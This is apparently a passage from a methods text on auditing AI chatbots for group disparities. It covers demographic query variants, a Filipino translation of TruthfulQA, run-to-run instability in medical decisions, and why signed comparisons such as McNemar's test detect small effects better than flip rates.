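A researcher can study the effect of wording by keeping the task fixed and changing how the user expresses it. Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) did this for search engines in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*. They had GPT-4 rewrite 129 queries as different people might type them, including a child, a retired nurse and a non-native speaker of English. Search systems worked significantly better for some of these user profiles than for others.

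One query asked what to do if antibiotics cause nausea. A neural search system scored 0.35 on it, on a 0-to-1 scale that rates the ranking of the top ten results. The system scored 0.13 on the non-native version, "What should one do when antibiotics make feel sick", but 0.50 on a plain paraphrase with the word "queasy", so any rewording can change the score a lot. To separate the effect of rewording from that of the user profile, the team also had GPT-4 write neutral variants with no user in mind.

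A rewrite can change the task as well as the wording. The child's version of the antibiotics query, which scored 0.10, asked about "medicine for sickness" without mentioning antibiotics, so a search engine could reasonably return different pages. Alaofi and colleagues had two people judge whether each variant in a 10% sample kept the original meaning. Judges also assessed whether a variant suited its supposed author, but they were all native English speakers, so they could judge whether a query looked like a non-native speaker's but not whether non-native speakers really write that way.

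Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, applied the approach to chatbots. They took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks and had a language model translate them into English at controlled levels of fluency, which gave 190,911 variants. Thirty-four models answered a sample of 5,000. Fluency had several dimensions, each on a four-point scale. A one-point increase on a dimension was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

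Some of this effect may come from lost information. The "content" dimension covers how fully the writer develops the request, and its lowest level calls for vague ideas. The model that graded the answers was shown a faithful translation of the original prompt, so a chatbot could lose marks for missing details that the degraded prompt had left out. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning. The effect of "mechanics" (spelling, punctuation and formatting) was among the larger ones and is harder to explain this way.

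Rewriting a task measures the effect of its wording, which a name swap holds fixed. If wording is a mediator, meaning that group membership affects error rates partly through how users word their requests, a name swap leaves out part of the disadvantage that users face.

### Translating a benchmark

Researchers usually compare languages by translating an existing test. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) is a Filipino translation of 790 questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Each question had one true and one false answer. Seven models answered every question in both English and Filipino, which gave 5,530 pairs of answers.

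| | Right in Filipino | Wrong in Filipino |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 4,568 | 670 |
| Wrong in English | 70 | 222 |

The models were right 94.7% of the time in English and 83.9% in Filipino. The gap of 10.8 points comes entirely from the pairs in which only one of the two answers was right. Of the 5,530 pairs, 670 were right only in English and 70 only in Filipino, and (670 − 70) / 5,530 = 10.8%. The gap ranged from 27 points for DeepSeek V3 to zero for GPT-5, the most accurate model in Filipino. GPT-5 got 18 questions wrong in each language, though not necessarily the same 18.

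Giving every group the same questions still requires choosing a standard mix. The gap was 12.5 points on questions written to mislead, which made up about 54% of the set, and 8.9 points on straightforward ones. If only 10% had been misleading, which may be closer to ordinary use, the average gap would have been 0.1 × 12.5 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 9.3 points.

Translation errors reintroduce a confounder by making questions harder in only one of the languages, and they are common enough to matter. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that native speakers on its research team found quality problems in MMMLU, a widely available translation of a large exam benchmark. Nery and colleagues used Google Translate, then had native speakers check and correct every question.

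GPT-5's results suggest a rough limit on the remaining damage. If an error made a question unanswerable, GPT-5 would have to guess and be wrong about half the time. It got only 18 of the 790 Filipino questions wrong, so probably no more than about 36 are unanswerable. Those would lower the average model's accuracy by about 2 points, much less than the gap. But clumsy wording could still have lowered weaker models' accuracy without affecting GPT-5, which may have recognised the English question behind it.

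Culture-bound questions are a harder problem, because even a perfectly translated question may come from the culture of one language's speakers and not the other's. TruthfulQA has strong Western roots, and on its questions about the American legal system and police procedures, the gap was 14 points. People probably write less about American police in Filipino than in English, so a model may have had less relevant Filipino text to learn from. A test about Philippine law might show a smaller gap or even reverse it.

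The translators kept the original meaning wherever they could. They left "penny" in English where Google Translate had changed it to "piso", the Philippine currency. "Piso" might be more natural for Filipino users, but it would change the question. Nery and colleagues describe another benchmark, VeritasQA, whose creators removed questions tied to particular places, cultures or times. Removing them makes the comparison fairer but leaves out much of what people ask about their own countries.

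### When nothing changes but the answer does

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in medical audits. They gave an AI agent 16 invented patient cases and ran each one ten times, unchanged. In each run, the agent made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid.

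Ten runs make 45 pairs, so there were 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the result was the same in all ten runs.

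Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when only the patient's or user's group changes. In a small pilot, changing the patient from a white man with private insurance to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but 5 of 24 also changed when the description stayed the same. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like evidence of bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim a demographic effect from the pilot, which covered only four cases and had a wording error in some of its prompts.

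Reducing the randomness of a model's output lowers the disagreement between runs but does not always remove it. Temperature controls the randomness of word choice. Setting it to zero removed all disagreement in three of the four models run on the team's own computer. The fourth still sometimes gave different answers across runs, as did a model run through an online service. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model. In any case, an audit should use the settings that real users get.

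### Why flip rates hide small effects

Let $a$ be the probability that a chatbot fails on a request with group A's cue, and $b$ the probability with group B's cue. If the auditor runs the request once with each cue, the outcome flips with probability

$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)=\underbrace{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}_{\text{run-to-run variation}}+(b-a)^2.$$

Two runs with A's cue would differ with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two runs with B's cue with probability $2b(1-b)$, so the first part on the right is the average of these two probabilities. The real effect, $b-a$, is squared, so an effect of 5 points (0.05) adds only a quarter of a point (0.0025) to the flip rate.

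A signed comparison keeps track of direction. It takes the share of requests that fail only with B's cue and subtracts the share that fail only with A's:

$$b(1-a)-a(1-b)=b-a.$$

Random variation cancels on average, and the effect remains at its full size. OpenAI's net stereotype rate works in the same way.

Suppose an auditor sends each of 1,000 hard requests once with A's cue and once with B's, and, as in the running example, each request has a 30% chance of failing with A's cue and a 35% chance with B's. On average, 245 requests fail only with B's cue and 195 only with A's. The flip rate is therefore 44.0%, only 0.25 percentage points above the 43.75% expected from random variation alone. The signed difference is 50 requests, or 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the auditor would need about 1,400 requests with the signed comparison. With the flip rate,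 the auditor would need about 310,000, even if the amount of random variation were known exactly.

The standard signed test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs that differ and tests whether they split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. In the Filipino study, random variation should have produced about as many changes in each direction, so it cannot explain a split of 670 to 70. The seven models answered the same questions, so the pairs are less independent than the test assumes, but Nery and colleagues also found significant gaps in five of the seven models separately.

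Signed comparisons can miss effects that point in opposite directions in different cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases in which a cue changed each probability by 10 percentage points. McNemar's test detected the effect 94% of the time when every change was an increase, but only 5% of the time when half were decreases. Reporting the signed difference separately for each kind of task helps if the direction depends on the task. To find effects that vary from case to case, the auditor has to run each case many times with both cues.

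### Designed tests and standardised logs

| | Designed test | Standardised logs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model respond differently when one cue changes? | Do the groups get different results on requests with the same recorded features? |
| Mix of tasks | The auditor's choice | Real requests, reweighted to a standard mix |
| Wording | Fixed, simulated or translated | What users really wrote |
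| Hidden task features | Equal, if rewriting or translation preserves the task | May differ between groups |

Name-swap tests and usage logs can disagree without either being wrong. A chatbot might give identical answers whatever the user's name and still fail one group more often because it handles that group's dialect badly. Swapping names is the right way to test whether the model reacts to a name, but an auditor who wants to know how well people fare should start with the logs, because a designed test leaves out most of what users bring to a conversation, including follow-up questions.

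An auditor can combine them by building the designed test from real requests, as Eloundou and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues did. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), for example, takes questions from an eating disorder forum and adds short biographies that vary the user's body size, gender and race. The auditor can then measure the cue's effect in each stratum and weight these effects by the same standard mix used for the logs.

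Another way is to measure a cue's effect in an experiment and its frequency in the logs. Tonneau and colleagues point out that responses to cues produce a gap between groups only if the groups use those cues differently. In the earlier example, where dialect accounted for the whole standardised gap of 2.6 points, the share of easy requests written in dialect was 25 points higher in group B than in group A, and the share of hard requests was 20 points higher. Easy requests in dialect had an error rate 4 points higher than other easy requests, and for hard requests the difference was 25 points.

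To test whether the dialect itself caused those errors, the auditor could have speakers of the dialect rewrite requests that users had sent in standard wording. Suppose this raised the error rate by only 2 points on easy requests and 10 on hard ones. At the pooled mix, dialect would then contribute

$$0.6 \times 2 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 10 \times 0.20 = 1.1 \text{ points}$$

to the gap. The other 1.5 points would probably come from something that tends to accompany dialect in real requests, such as missing details, and teaching the chatbot the dialect would not remove them. If the rewritten requests instead showed the full 4 and 25 points, the developer would have good reason to expect that better handling of dialect would close the standardised gap.
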